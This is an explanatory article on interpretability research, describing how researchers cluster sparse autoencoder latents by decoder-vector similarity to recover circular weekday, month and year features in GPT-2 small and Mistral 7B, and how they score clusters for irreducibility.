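# Grouping sparse autoencoder latents after training to recover multidimensional features

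## Background: single-direction latents and features with several dimensions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of another network, usually a language model, to break them into interpretable parts called latents. Each latent has a single direction and a value for how strongly that direction is present. Some features need more than one dimension. For example, a language model can represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which spans two dimensions. Grouping methods sort the latents of a trained SAE into sets, with the aim that each set recovers one whole multidimensional feature.

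### What an SAE computes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Mistral 7B, an open language model, this vector has 4,096 entries, so it represents a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

Inspecting the entries one at a time reveals little. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the model represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that small networks trained on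 synthetic data show superposition when features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs. Features whose directions overlap interfere with one another, and the network needs a nonlinear step to filter out the interference.

An SAE tries to undo superposition. It has many units, called latents, usually far more than the activation vector has entries, and training pushes it to use only a few of them on any one input. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list $f$ of latent activations:

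$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e\,(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned constant vectors (biases), and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A latent fires on an input when its activation is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small, averaged over a very large number of activation vectors:

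$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, with a weight $\lambda$ chosen by the researcher. Bricken and colleagues fix the length of every decoder vector at 1. Without this constraint, training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

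In the SAE that Bricken and colleagues study most closely, 4,096 latents reconstruct vectors with 512 entries. There are infinitely many ways to write such a vector as a weighted sum of 4,096 directions, and the sparsity penalty favors those that use few. Later SAEs often change this penalty, for example by fixing how many latents may fire at once, but they keep the weighted sum of decoder vectors. These SAEs are all flat, meaning that nothing in the loss links one latent to another.

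### Why a weekday does not fit on one latent

People usually interpret a trained SAE one latent at a time, collecting the texts on which a latent fires and naming it after what they have in common. This assumes that concepts are directions in activation space and that each latent stands for one concept. The LessWrong essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* treats these as distinct assumptions. They are logically independent because every unit of a representation could have a clear meaning even if the format were more complicated than a sum of directions.

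A latent's activation is zero or positive and its contribution lies along one ray, so it can represent only an amount. That suits a concept such as "this text is in Arabic", which can be more or less strongly present. The day of the week is different because it has seven values in cyclic order, with Sunday as close to Monday as Tuesday is.

The seven days of the week cannot be placed on a line with equal distances between consecutive days, including from Sunday back to Monday, because an odd number of equal steps left or right cannot return to the starting point. Seven directions at right angles would put every day equally far from every other, which loses their order. A plane can preserve both the spacing and the order. If day $k$ is at the point $(\cos 2\pi k/7,\ \sin 2\pi k/7)$, the days form a regular heptagon, and adding three days rotates it by three sevenths of a full circle. Engels,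 Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

A feature that the model represents by a position in a subspace of two or more dimensions is a multidimensional feature. The picture of superposition needs only a small change to admit it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write an activation vector as

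$$x = \sum_i S_i\, f_i$$

where the matrix $S_i$ holds the axes of the subspace that belongs to feature $i$, and $f_i$ is now the feature's own position within that subspace, a short vector instead of a single number. Most features are absent on any given input, as before. If every subspace has one dimension, the formula reduces to the older picture of single directions.

The question of what an SAE does with such features dates from 2023, when Bricken and colleagues found that latents came in tight clusters that grew with the size of the dictionary. Base64 (a way of writing data as text) had one latent in an SAE of 512 latents, three in one of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. This did not fit their starting idea that features are discrete, one-dimensional things that repel each other and so spread evenly through the space. Among other explanations, they speculated that some features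 are "feature manifolds", continuous objects of higher dimension. They noted that some manifolds have no unique description as a finite number of one-dimensional features, which might be why the latents kept splitting. They did not test this idea.

### Two ways to represent one circle

A few months earlier, Chris Olah and Josh Batson described two ways that neurons could represent a multidimensional feature, in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). An image model that detects curves has to represent their orientation, which varies around a circle. Two neurons could do this, one encoding the sine of the angle and the other the cosine. Earlier work on a real image model instead found about ten neurons, each responding to curves in its own range of orientations. Olah and Batson called their own experiments extremely preliminary, but the same two options exist for an SAE's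 latents.

Suppose the activation vectors are the points $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ of a circle. Two latents can reconstruct them exactly if their decoder vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, their activations are $1+\cos\theta$ and $1+\sin\theta$, and the bias $b_d$ is $(-1,-1)$. Because latent activations cannot be negative, the bias shifts the circle to where both coordinates are non-negative. Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with two latents on such a circle and got this kind of solution, with both latents active on every point. This is an example of spanning, in which a small fixed set of latents fires on every value of the feature and their decoder vectors span its subspace.

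When the same experiment used ten latents, the bias instead went to roughly zero, the decoder vectors spread around the circle, and only some of the latents fired on any one point. This is tiling, in which each latent covers an arc and all of them are needed to cover the circle.

The sparsity penalty explains the change. The activations in the two-latent solution above sum to 2 on average, and no other pair of latents can rebuild the circle exactly with a smaller sum. With four evenly spaced decoder vectors and no bias, the smallest sum that still gives an exact reconstruction averages about 1.27. For eight it is about 1.05, and for 24 about 1.006. It can never go below 1, because unit-length vectors have to add up to a point at distance 1 from the centre. More latents therefore keep lowering the loss, but by smaller and smaller amounts. A trained encoder only approximates these ideal codes,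 but Michaud and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained SAEs of different sizes on a circle. Finer tiling reduced the total loss slightly, and dozens of latents could tile the circle before the loss stopped falling.

They worry that an SAE of limited size will spend latents on tiling a common feature and have fewer left for rarer ones. In one of their simulations, a single common manifold takes most of the dictionary, even though each extra latent on it helps only a little, and an SAE with 100 million latents finds only 3 million features. But when they also let the distance from the centre vary, between 0.5 and 2, their SAEs did not tile, and extra latents soon stopped helping. They leave open which case real models resemble. The weekday circles are a reason to doubt that SAEs tile such features in real models, since Engels and colleagues describe them as closer to cones, with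 a strength that varies as well as the position.

An SAE trained on a real model can fall between these two solutions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), which uses "capture" to mean spanning, reports this for SAEs of five designs trained on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. More latents took part in each feature than its subspace required, and the latents' ranges overlapped. The two-latent solution is also likely to be rare because it relies on the bias, which is the same for every input, while weekdays appear on only a small share of tokens.

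### Why anyone would group latents, and on what evidence

In the spanning solution, with Monday at angle zero, the cosine latent has activation 2.00 on Monday, 1.62 on Tuesday and Sunday, 0.78 on Wednesday and Saturday, and 0.10 on Thursday and Friday. Someone who reads its strongest examples would call it a Monday latent that also fires on other days, and might dismiss those other activations as noise. Its activation alone does not distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Together, the two latents' activations give each day a distinct pair of numbers, and the pairs plot as a heptagon.

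When latents tile a circular feature such as the days of the week, each latent can be easy to interpret even though none of them shows the circle. A latent that covers the arc around Monday works well as a Monday detector, and seven such latents, one per day, could reconstruct the whole week without error. But no single latent contains the other six days or their order. That information lies in the relative directions of the seven decoder vectors.

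The choice of latents is also partly arbitrary. Engels and colleagues note that when an SAE has several latents for a circle, they have no canonical set of directions, so two training runs can settle on different ones. Bhalla and colleagues use this to explain the complaint that SAEs give different latents each time they are trained. They give a similar explanation for the brittle results researchers get when they try to change a model's behaviour by turning up one latent. On a circle, this moves the activation along a straight line, off the circle and away from any value the feature normally takes.

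So the circle is a property of a set of latents, but the SAE does not identify which latents form a set. Recovering the feature requires finding the latents that belong together, reconstructing the activations from only those latents, and looking at the resulting shape. There are two sources of evidence for which latents belong together.

One sign that latents belong to the same feature is a small angle between their decoder vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Bricken and colleagues observed that latents with similar meanings have decoder vectors at small angles. A finely tiled circle should show this strongly. With 24 evenly spaced latents, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97, and a chain of close neighbours connects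 even latents that point in opposite directions. Engels and colleagues base their search on this expectation. They argue that the sparsity penalty discourages a two-latent solution, so an SAE is likely to learn many latents for a circle, with decoder vectors close together. If the SAE does span the circle with two latents at right angles, their cosine similarity is 0, the same as for two unrelated latents. A small angle can also have other causes. Bricken and colleagues suspected that decoder vectors often lie close together because the latents have similar effects on the model's next-token predictions.

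The other source of evidence is firing statistics, above all co-activation, where two latents fire on the same input. Two latents that span a circle fire together all the time, whatever the angle between them. When latents tile the circle instead, neighbours fire together where their arcs overlap. Distant latents almost never do, which can itself be a clue that they belong to the same feature. Bhalla and colleagues consider firing statistics the more principled source, but co-activation can also mislead. Separate concepts often appear in the same texts, so their latents fire together, and a latent that fires on nearly everything co-activates with every other latent without belonging to any of their features.

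Grouping latents after training resembles an older method in statistics. Independent component analysis (ICA) separates observed signals into one-dimensional sources that are as independent of each other as possible, and a further step groups these sources by the dependence that remains between them. The analyst then treats each group as a single source with several dimensions, much as someone who groups latents treats each group as one feature.

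## Weekday and month circles found by clustering decoder vectors

Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B by grouping latents according to the angles between their decoder vectors, and nobody had marked the calendar latents beforehand. The team posted the procedure in May 2024 and published it at ICLR in 2025.

### The procedure

The first step sorts the latents into clusters by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. It uses nothing else, such as the texts on which a latent fires. The second step takes one cluster $C$ at a time, runs the SAE on a large set of activation vectors, and rebuilds each vector $x$ from the latents of that cluster alone:

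$$r_C(x) = \sum_{i \in C} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $r_C(x)$ is the decoder's weighted sum over only the latents in the cluster, without the constant $b_d$. If no latent in the cluster fires on $x$, the procedure discards $x$. The third step is to look for a shape in the remaining vectors.

The rebuilding matters because an activation vector carries many features at once. For GPT-2 small, the team used SAEs that Joseph Bloom released in 2024 with the post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. The number of latents that fire on a token ranges from about 5 in the first SAE to about 70 in the ninth. On the word "Monday", most of these latents will concern other things, such as the topic of the text or the grammar of the sentence. Setting the latents outside the cluster to zero leaves only what the cluster contributes.

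Most features are absent from most tokens, so without the filter nearly all the points in a plot would be at zero. For example, Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, has a list called "Day of the Week - Spectral Clustering Experiment" for the GPT-2 SAE that the team clustered. One latent on the list fires on 0.092% of tokens, so 25 latents that fire this often could together fire on at most 2.3% of tokens.

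The rebuilt vectors have as many entries as the originals (768 in GPT-2 small), so the researchers use principal component analysis (PCA) to visualize them. PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Plotting two of these components gives a two-dimensional picture of the cluster. A person can check the picture for a circle, or a program can test whether the points split into independent parts.

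### Why similar decoder vectors should belong to one feature

Engels and colleagues justify the first step with a simple version of the clustering. In this version, each latent is a node in a graph, and two latents are linked if the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors is at least a threshold $T$. The clusters are the graph's connected components, meaning the sets of latents connected by chains of links.

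A two-dimensional feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Suppose such a feature is common enough, and the SAE large enough, for the SAE to reconstruct it. If the SAE used only two latents for the feature, both would have to be active whenever the feature is, because otherwise some of its values would lie along a single line and it would be reducible. The sparsity penalty discourages this solution, so the SAE should instead learn many latents at small angles to one another. The links between these latents survive the threshold, so the latents end up in one cluster. Engels and colleagues conclude that one of the clusters is likely to match the feature exactly.

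The strength of this pressure depends on the penalty. The paper writes the loss with a count of active latents, but gradient descent cannot minimise that count, so in practice the paper replaces it with a sum of $f_i^{\,p}$ for some $p$ between 0 and 1. Under a pure count, extra latents help only if many values of the feature lie close to some latent's ray, because one latent alone can represent only points on its own ray, while two latents in a plane can already represent every point between their directions. Seven latents could be enough for the seven weekdays, but a quantity that varies continuously around a circle would need many more.

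Whether clustering finds a circle also depends on how many latents lie on it. If $n$ latents are spread evenly around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of $\cos(2\pi/n)$, which is 0 for four latents, 0.31 for five, 0.5 for six, 0.62 for seven and 0.87 for twelve. With a threshold of 0.5, a ring of six or more latents forms one cluster, but a ring of five splits into single latents even though all five lie in the same plane.

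Engels and colleagues also say that the spaces spanned by different clusters are approximately at right angles, up to the threshold, because decoder vectors in different clusters have low similarity. But vectors can have low similarity without their clusters spanning nearly perpendicular spaces. For example, three latents could lie in one plane, at 0°, 30° and 100°. The first two have a cosine similarity of 0.87 and form a cluster. The third has similarities of −0.17 and 0.34 to them, so a threshold of 0.5 leaves it out, although it lies in the plane that the other two span. The argument makes it plausible that the latents of a finely tiled feature will form one cluster, but a feature with uneven gaps between its latents could still be split across several.

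### Circles with a known answer

Before turning to language models, the team tested these ideas on synthetic data. The first test compared two latents spanning a circle with ten spread around it. The sparsity penalty had a weight of 0.1, and training ran for 20,000 steps. The activations summed to 1.93 on average with two latents, and to 1.27 and 1.28 in two runs with ten.

The drop agrees with the claim that sparsity discourages the two-latent solution, but the sum stayed well above the 1.05 that eight evenly spaced latents can reach. If each of the ten latents fires on half of the circle, in proportion to the cosine of the angle between its decoder vector and the point, the reconstruction is exact and the activations sum to $4/\pi$, or 1.27, which matches the measured value. If the SAE found a solution like this, its latents overlap heavily, with about five active on any point, instead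 of each covering its own narrow arc.

The second test checked whether clustering could separate two features. Each data point had ten coordinates and fell, with equal probability, on a circle in the plane of the first two coordinates or on a circle in the plane of the third and fourth. Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with 64 latents on these points. Nearly every latent that remained in use lined up with one of the two planes.

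They then applied spectral clustering, which treats pairwise similarities as the strengths of links in a network and looks for groups of nodes with strong links within them and weak links between them. They set the number of clusters to two, and the clusters matched the two planes exactly. Two latents on opposite sides of the same circle have a cosine similarity of −1, lower than the similarity of about 0 between latents from different circles, so the method has to join opposite sides through the latents that lie between them. Reconstructing the points from one cluster at a time recovered the two circles almost perfectly.

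In other respects the test was easy, because it met three conditions that a language model does not: the planes were exactly at right angles, no point contained both features, and the researchers knew how many clusters to ask for.

### GPT-2 small

For GPT-2 small, the researchers clustered the 24,576 latents of the layer 7 SAE. They again used spectral clustering, this time with 1,000 clusters averaging about 25 latents each. They examined roughly 500 of the clusters by plotting the first four principal components of the rebuilt vectors.

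One of the authors explained how they chose the 500 in a comment under *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a 2024 essay by Jake Mendel of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They ranked the clusters by the average cosine similarity between their latents and plotted the top half. Most of the 500 did not look interesting, but the commenter named twelve clusters that might have interesting structure. Several were about numbers or amounts of money, and others seemed to contain a direction between opposites, such as "up" and "down" or Republican and Democrat.

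The paper's main examples are three clusters whose points appear to form circles in calendar order, one for the days of the week, one for the months of the year and one for the years of the twentieth century. The circles for days and months appear in the second and third principal components, and the circle for years in the third and fourth.

The important result is that the days and months appear in order. Seven points placed at random around a ring would have a 1 in 360 chance of matching the order of the week, counting both directions as the same. For twelve months, the chance is about 1 in 20 million. The researchers did choose the clearest pair of components for each plot, but that gave them only a handful of chances per cluster, far too few to produce the order of the months by luck. Mendel makes a related point in the essay, writing that the order of the days matters because high cosine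 similarity between weekday latents, or even a shared subspace, would have been much less surprising.

In these plots the first principal component measures intensity, or how strongly the feature is present. Points with greater intensity also lie farther from the centre of the circle, so the points for one day form a spoke. Adding the first component to the plot turns the circle into a cone, which starts at a tip where the feature is almost absent and widens as intensity grows.

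Part of the cone may come from the procedure. Each rebuilt vector is a sum of decoder vectors with positive weights. If the decoder vectors in a cluster all have a positive component in some shared direction, their sum will too, and that component will be larger when the latents are more active. Any such cluster will tend to have a component that looks like intensity, whether or not it represents a cycle. The cone is therefore weaker evidence about how GPT-2 represents weekdays than the order of the days around it is.

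The shared direction also makes the latents easier to cluster. If seven decoder vectors, one per day, are spaced evenly around a flat circle, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and the most distant days −0.90. If every vector is also tilted to 45° from a common axis perpendicular to the circle, these values become 0.81 and 0.05.

Another commenter on Mendel's essay examined the weekday latents in this SAE and found that they tend to fire on several days, with different strengths, rather than on one day each. When the commenter applied PCA directly to the latents' decoder vectors, the days came out in the correct order, but the pattern was much harder to see than in the rebuilt points. This is a reason to include the second step, since the decoder vectors alone don't capture how strongly the latents fire together on a given token.

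The latents also differ in more than which day they prefer. Neuronpedia's automatically written description of the latent that fires on 0.092% of tokens refers to specific days followed by a time indicator. The next words this latent promotes most are "morning" and "afternoon". Neuronpedia describes another latent on the same list as "mentions of days of the week". A cluster built from angles can therefore mix latents for the day itself with latents for the phrase around it.

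A separate study of the next layer supports the idea that decoder vectors of calendar latents lie close together. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* describes a group of latents that each respond to a single year. UMAP, which projects high-dimensional vectors onto a plane while trying to keep near neighbours close, placed most of these latents in a tight group. HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions without needing the number of clusters in advance, then found a corresponding cluster. The target latents were already known, so this was more a check on them than a blind search. The study also describes a direction for time that matches no single latent.

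### Mistral 7B

No suitable SAE was available for Mistral 7B, so Engels and colleagues trained their own on layers 8, 16 and 24 of the model's 32. Each has 65,536 latents, sixteen times the dimension of an activation vector. They trained on over a billion tokens of text with a sparsity penalty of $p = 1/2$, which is between penalizing the sum of activations ($p = 1$) and the number of active latents ($p = 0$). About 1,000 latents in each SAE were dead, meaning that they never fire.

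With 65,536 latents there are about 2.1 billion pairs to compare, and the team found it difficult to run spectral clustering on them all at once. They replaced it with a cheaper method:

1. Link each latent to the two latents whose decoder vectors are most similar to its own.
2. Treat every link as running both ways.
3. Remove links with a cosine similarity below 0.5.
4. Take the connected components as clusters.

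On an evenly tiled circle, a latent's two nearest neighbours are the ones on either side, so linking each latent to those two is enough to close the ring. The method doesn't need a preset number of clusters, and clusters can differ greatly in size. On the layer 8 SAE, it produced about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 latents each.

The researchers inspected about 2,000 clusters by eye. They again found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year, but nothing else that was both obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. They did not find the circle of years they had seen in GPT-2.

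Unlike the GPT-2 plots, the two circles include a group of points for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and points for the seasons among the months. Tokens for "winter", for example, fall between December and January. The clustered latents fire on these words even though they are not names of days or months, and place them where their meaning fits on the calendar. This makes it harder to dismiss the circles as arrangements of seven or twelve particular words. "Winter" may still land there because it appears in similar texts to "December" and "January", but a model that learns from text would have to learn the calendar from such evidence anyway.

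The team also tested whether the model uses the plane that clustering found. They changed a weekday's position in the plane and observed how the model answered calendar questions. This provides evidence about whether the cluster is a real feature of the model, which cannot be determined from a plot.

### How much depends on the threshold

The Mistral method used two neighbours and a threshold of 0.5. To see how much these choices mattered, the researchers reran the clustering with two, three or four neighbours and thresholds between 0.10 and 1.00. For each setting, they found the cluster that best matched the original weekday cluster by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of latents two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common.

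The number of neighbours made little difference, but the threshold produced three regimes. At low thresholds, almost all links survive and the latents, including the weekday ones, merge into one very large cluster. In a middle range, which Engels and colleagues call "reasonably stable", the weekday latents form their own cluster. At high thresholds, few links survive and the weekday latents split into separate clusters.

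A stable range means that the weekday circle does not depend on one particular setting. But the comparison uses the team's own cluster as the standard, and that cluster came from a threshold of 0.5. A high Jaccard similarity therefore shows only that a different setting gives nearly the same set of latents. The set could still be wrong, for instance by missing some latents that the weekday feature uses.

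The test also covers only one feature. The same threshold applies to the whole SAE, and the middle range for weekdays may not be the middle range for other features. A feature with fewer latents, spaced further apart, would need a lower threshold to stay in one cluster, and at that threshold the weekdays might merge with other latents.

Engels and colleagues suggest two improvements. One is hierarchical clustering with single linkage, which starts with every latent in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters that contain the most similar pair of latents. Stopping at a given similarity gives the same clusters as the simple threshold graph that links every pair of latents at least that similar. A single run would give the clusters at every threshold, so a researcher could look for each feature at the threshold where its latents cluster together.

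The other suggestion is to link latents if their decoder vectors point in similar directions or if they often fire together. The team expects this to give a large improvement. However, according to the co-author who commented on Mendel's essay, an early attempt to group latents by the Jaccard similarity of the inputs on which they fire did not produce interesting clusters, whereas cosine similarity did.

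### Why so few features appeared

The researchers inspected about 2,500 clusters across the two models and found convincing circles in five. They say they do not know why there were not more, but they suggest four possible reasons: they may have failed to interpret some good candidates, most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak to find some features, or there may be few to find.

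There is some support for the first reason. People recognise a ring of weekdays at once because they already know the order, but they have no such picture for most of what a language model might represent. When the team coloured the points in some GPT-2 clusters by the next token in the text instead of the current one, the clusters for "such" and "B" showed some additional grouping. The pattern might reflect the model's predictions about what follows, but people would not have looked for it.

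The second reason is that the team searched using plots that show only two components at a time. If a feature's values covered the surface of a sphere, every such plot would show a filled disc, indistinguishable from an ordinary blob. For GPT-2 clusters, the team also inspected only the first four components, and a feature with many dimensions could vary in ways that these leave out.

The clustering may have a weakness beyond the choice of threshold, because ranking the GPT-2 clusters by average cosine similarity favoured certain shapes. Decoder vectors spread evenly around a flat circle have a slightly negative average, −0.17 for seven vectors. Such a cluster would rank below a cluster of unrelated latents, whose average is near zero, and would probably be excluded from the top 500. If the seven vectors also lean at 45° towards a common axis, their average rises to 0.42. The ranking was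 therefore much more likely to bring up cones than flat circles, which may partly explain why the calendar features it found are cones. It would also miss a feature spanned by two latents at right angles.

Readers of the result disagree most about whether there are few such features. The co-author commented that interesting geometry "didn't seem ubiquitous" in these models, though larger models, larger SAEs or better methods might change that. In Apollo Research's essay, Mendel draws the opposite conclusion from the same circles. He suspects a streetlight effect, in which people find what is easiest to see. A circle fits in two dimensions, and earlier work had shown small networks using circles to do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), so researchers were ready to notice one. He argues that once some decoder vectors turn out to have meaningful positions, it is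 more natural to expect such structure everywhere than to expect the occasional circle.

A commenter on the essay replied that circles may also be common for a mathematical reason. A circle is essentially the only non-trivial way to represent addition that wraps around, so circles should appear wherever a model handles cycles, whatever researchers expect to find. That would explain why circles for days and months appeared in both models. But we can infer little from it about features that are not cycles, which could be numerous and still be missed when researchers search by eye.

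The count of five circles is therefore a lower limit on what these SAEs contain. It can't be used to estimate how common multidimensional features are, because the search could detect only some shapes and nobody knows what share of the features have those shapes. Engels later questioned the approach more broadly in *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, a post about training SAEs with groups built in. He writes that there might be many more feature manifolds than concepts, in which case a dictionary of latents may be the wrong tool for finding them.

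## Testing whether a cluster is one feature

Visual inspection works for weekdays but not for most clusters, and a cluster may contain latents from two separate features whose decoder vectors happen to be similar. Engels and colleagues therefore defined when a multidimensional feature is a combination of smaller ones, turned the definition into two computable scores, and used them to rank all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters. They also tested whether Mistral 7B uses the plane of its weekday cluster.

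### Separable features and mixtures

In this definition, a feature is a function $f$ that gives a vector for every input on which the feature is active. Some inputs are more common than others, so these vectors have a probability distribution. The feature is reducible if some rotation $R$ and shift $c$ split its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$,

$$R f + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

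and the distribution $p(a,b)$ is either separable or a mixture.

A feature is separable if its parts are independent, meaning $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, so knowing one part gives no information about the other. Engels and colleagues use latitude and longitude as an example. Every place has both coordinates, but if the two vary independently, they don't consider them one feature just because they appear together. ICA uses the same notion of independence. Normally distributed points are always separable, because some rotation makes their coordinates independent.

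In a mixture, one part is exactly zero on a share $w$ of the inputs, with $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$$

Here $\delta(b)$ puts all its probability on $b = 0$, and the two distributions $p_1(a)\,\delta(b)$ and $p_2$ never overlap. Dog breed is an example, if the model gives each breed its own axis. A poodle has a 1 on the poodle axis and a 0 on all the others. The breeds together occupy many dimensions, but no input uses more than one of them, so they are better described as many one-dimensional features.

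A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

Whether a feature meets this definition depends on the text as well as the model. Latitude and longitude are not independent on Earth, since nearly every town south of 50° S is at the southern end of South America. The two coordinates would be somewhat dependent in texts that mention places all over the world, and strongly dependent in texts about one long, narrow, slanting country. The model's representation of location could therefore count as reducible on one set of texts and irreducible on another.

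The strict definition also excludes the weekdays. If the seven days lie exactly at the corners of a heptagon and are equally common, a line through any two corners contains two sevenths of the points. Choosing $b$ as the distance from that line makes the feature a mixture with $w = 2/7$. The same argument applies to any feature that takes a finite number of exact values in a plane.

Real activations are more spread out than this. Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B also uses the space between the days by giving it phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30, the early version lay closer to Sunday on the circle and the late version closer to Tuesday. They note that their test does not require a feature to be continuous, although continuity would make the feature look less like a mixture.

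### Scoring the degree of reducibility

Because real data rarely satisfy the definition exactly, the team replaced each condition with a number. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all the ways of splitting the feature:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad I(a;b) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$. It is zero if $a$ and $b$ are independent. The index uses the minimum over rotations because a feature is reducible if even one rotation separates its parts, so a high $S$ is evidence that no rotation separates them.

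In two dimensions a rotation is a single angle, so a program can try many of them. Engels and colleagues centre and rescale the points, then try 1,000 angles. At each angle they divide a 6 by 6 square around the centre into a 40 by 40 grid, use the share of points in each cell as $p(a,b)$, and calculate the sum. $S$ is the lowest of the 1,000 results.

This estimate tends to be too high when there are few points relative to the 1,600 cells. If each point sits alone in its cell, its row nearly determines its column, even if the two coordinates are independent. By a rough calculation, 100 points from a round normal distribution would score more than 2 bits on this grid, although the true value is zero. The formula doesn't correct for this, so a cluster that fires on very few tokens could get a high separability index just because it is rare.

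The ε-mixture index measures how many of the points lie close to a single line:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; \mathbb{P}\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v \cdot f + c)^2\big]}\right)$$

In a plane, the vector $v$ and the number $c$ define a line, and $|v \cdot f + c|$ is proportional to a point's distance from it. The index is the largest share of points that can fall within a narrow band around one such line, and a high value suggests a mixture. The band extends on each side by $\epsilon$ times the root-mean-square distance of the points from the line, and the team set $\epsilon$ to 0.1. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of reading notes on this and related work, gives an example in which 60% of the points lie mostly along one axis and 40% along another. A band along the first axis contains about 60% of the points, so the index is about 0.6.

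The program uses gradient descent to search for the $v$ and $c$ whose band contains the largest share of points. A hard boundary gives no gradient because each point is either inside or outside, so the program starts with a soft boundary that partially counts nearby points. The boundary sharpens over 10,000 steps, and the final count uses a hard one. Gradient descent can miss the best band, which makes the index too low and the feature look less like a mixture than it is.

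Engels and colleagues applied both scores to four synthetic features and to the GPT-2 weekday cluster. They measured the weekday cluster in the plane of its second and third principal components, where the circle appears. The table shows the results, and its last column combines the two scores into the product the team later used for its ranking.

| Points | ε-mixture index $M$ | Separability index $S$ (bits) | $S \times (1-M)$ |
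|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic a, labelled reducible | 0.640 | 0.369 | 0.13 |
| Synthetic b, labelled irreducible | 0.178 | 2.683 | 2.20 |
| Synthetic c, labelled reducible | 0.079 | 0.116 | 0.11 |
| Synthetic d, labelled irreducible | 0.259 | 0.254 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 weekdays, components 2 and 3 | 0.475 | 0.951 | 0.50 |

Feature b's scores are far from those of the other features, but feature d is harder to classify. The team labels feature d irreducible, but describes its scores as those of a feature that is likely a mixture and likely separable. The label may be a mistake. If it is correct, the scores barely distinguish an irreducible feature from a reducible one.

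The weekday cluster lies between these examples. On a perfect circle the best band would contain about 22% of the points, and on a perfect heptagon about 29%. For the weekday cluster, it contains 47.5%, well above the 25.9% for feature d, which the team considered a likely mixture. The cone shape may partly explain this. Points near the tip, where the weekday feature is weak, lie close together whatever the day, so one band can contain many of them.

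The separability index gives stronger evidence than the mixture index that the weekday cluster is one feature. The weekdays score 0.951 bits, about half the 1.95 bits of a perfect heptagon, but most GPT-2 clusters score below 0.2, according to *Notes on Geometry Papers*. On the mixture index, the same notes report that most clusters score above 0.4, so the weekdays' 0.475 stands out much less, though Engels and colleagues describe the weekday plane as less of a mixture than is typical. They set no cut-off for either score, so their claim that the cluster is irreducible is relative to other clusters.

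### The weekday, month and year clusters in the ranking

A cluster can have more than two dimensions, and trying every split of a larger space would take too much computation. Engels and colleagues instead calculated both indices in four planes per cluster, made from principal components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5, or in fewer planes if the cluster was too small. They averaged each index across the planes, then ranked the 1,000 clusters by $S \times (1 - M)$, which is high for clusters that are hard to separate and do not look like mixtures.

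The weekday cluster ranked 9th, the year cluster 15th and the month cluster 28th. If the scores were unrelated to the circles, the chance of all three ranking in the top 28 would be about 1 in 50,000. So the scores depend on something the three circles have in common.

The team also sorted the clusters by each index separately, then ranked them by the better of their two positions. Under this rule the weekdays came 8th, the years 12th and the months 105th, so a researcher looking only at the top 100 would have missed the months. Two lists can put at most 104 clusters in their first 52 places, so the month cluster cannot have been among the first 52 on either index. It did well under the product rule because it scored fairly well on both. The paper presents the product as just one of many ways to turn two scores into a ranking, and the definition doesn't favour any of them.

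Eight clusters ranked above the weekdays, and 25 of the top 28 were not among the three circles. The team plotted the top clusters, coloured the points by the current token, and reported clear patterns in all of them. In their discussion, they name only the clusters for weekdays, "such" and "B", and do not interpret the others.

### What a ranking without known answers can show

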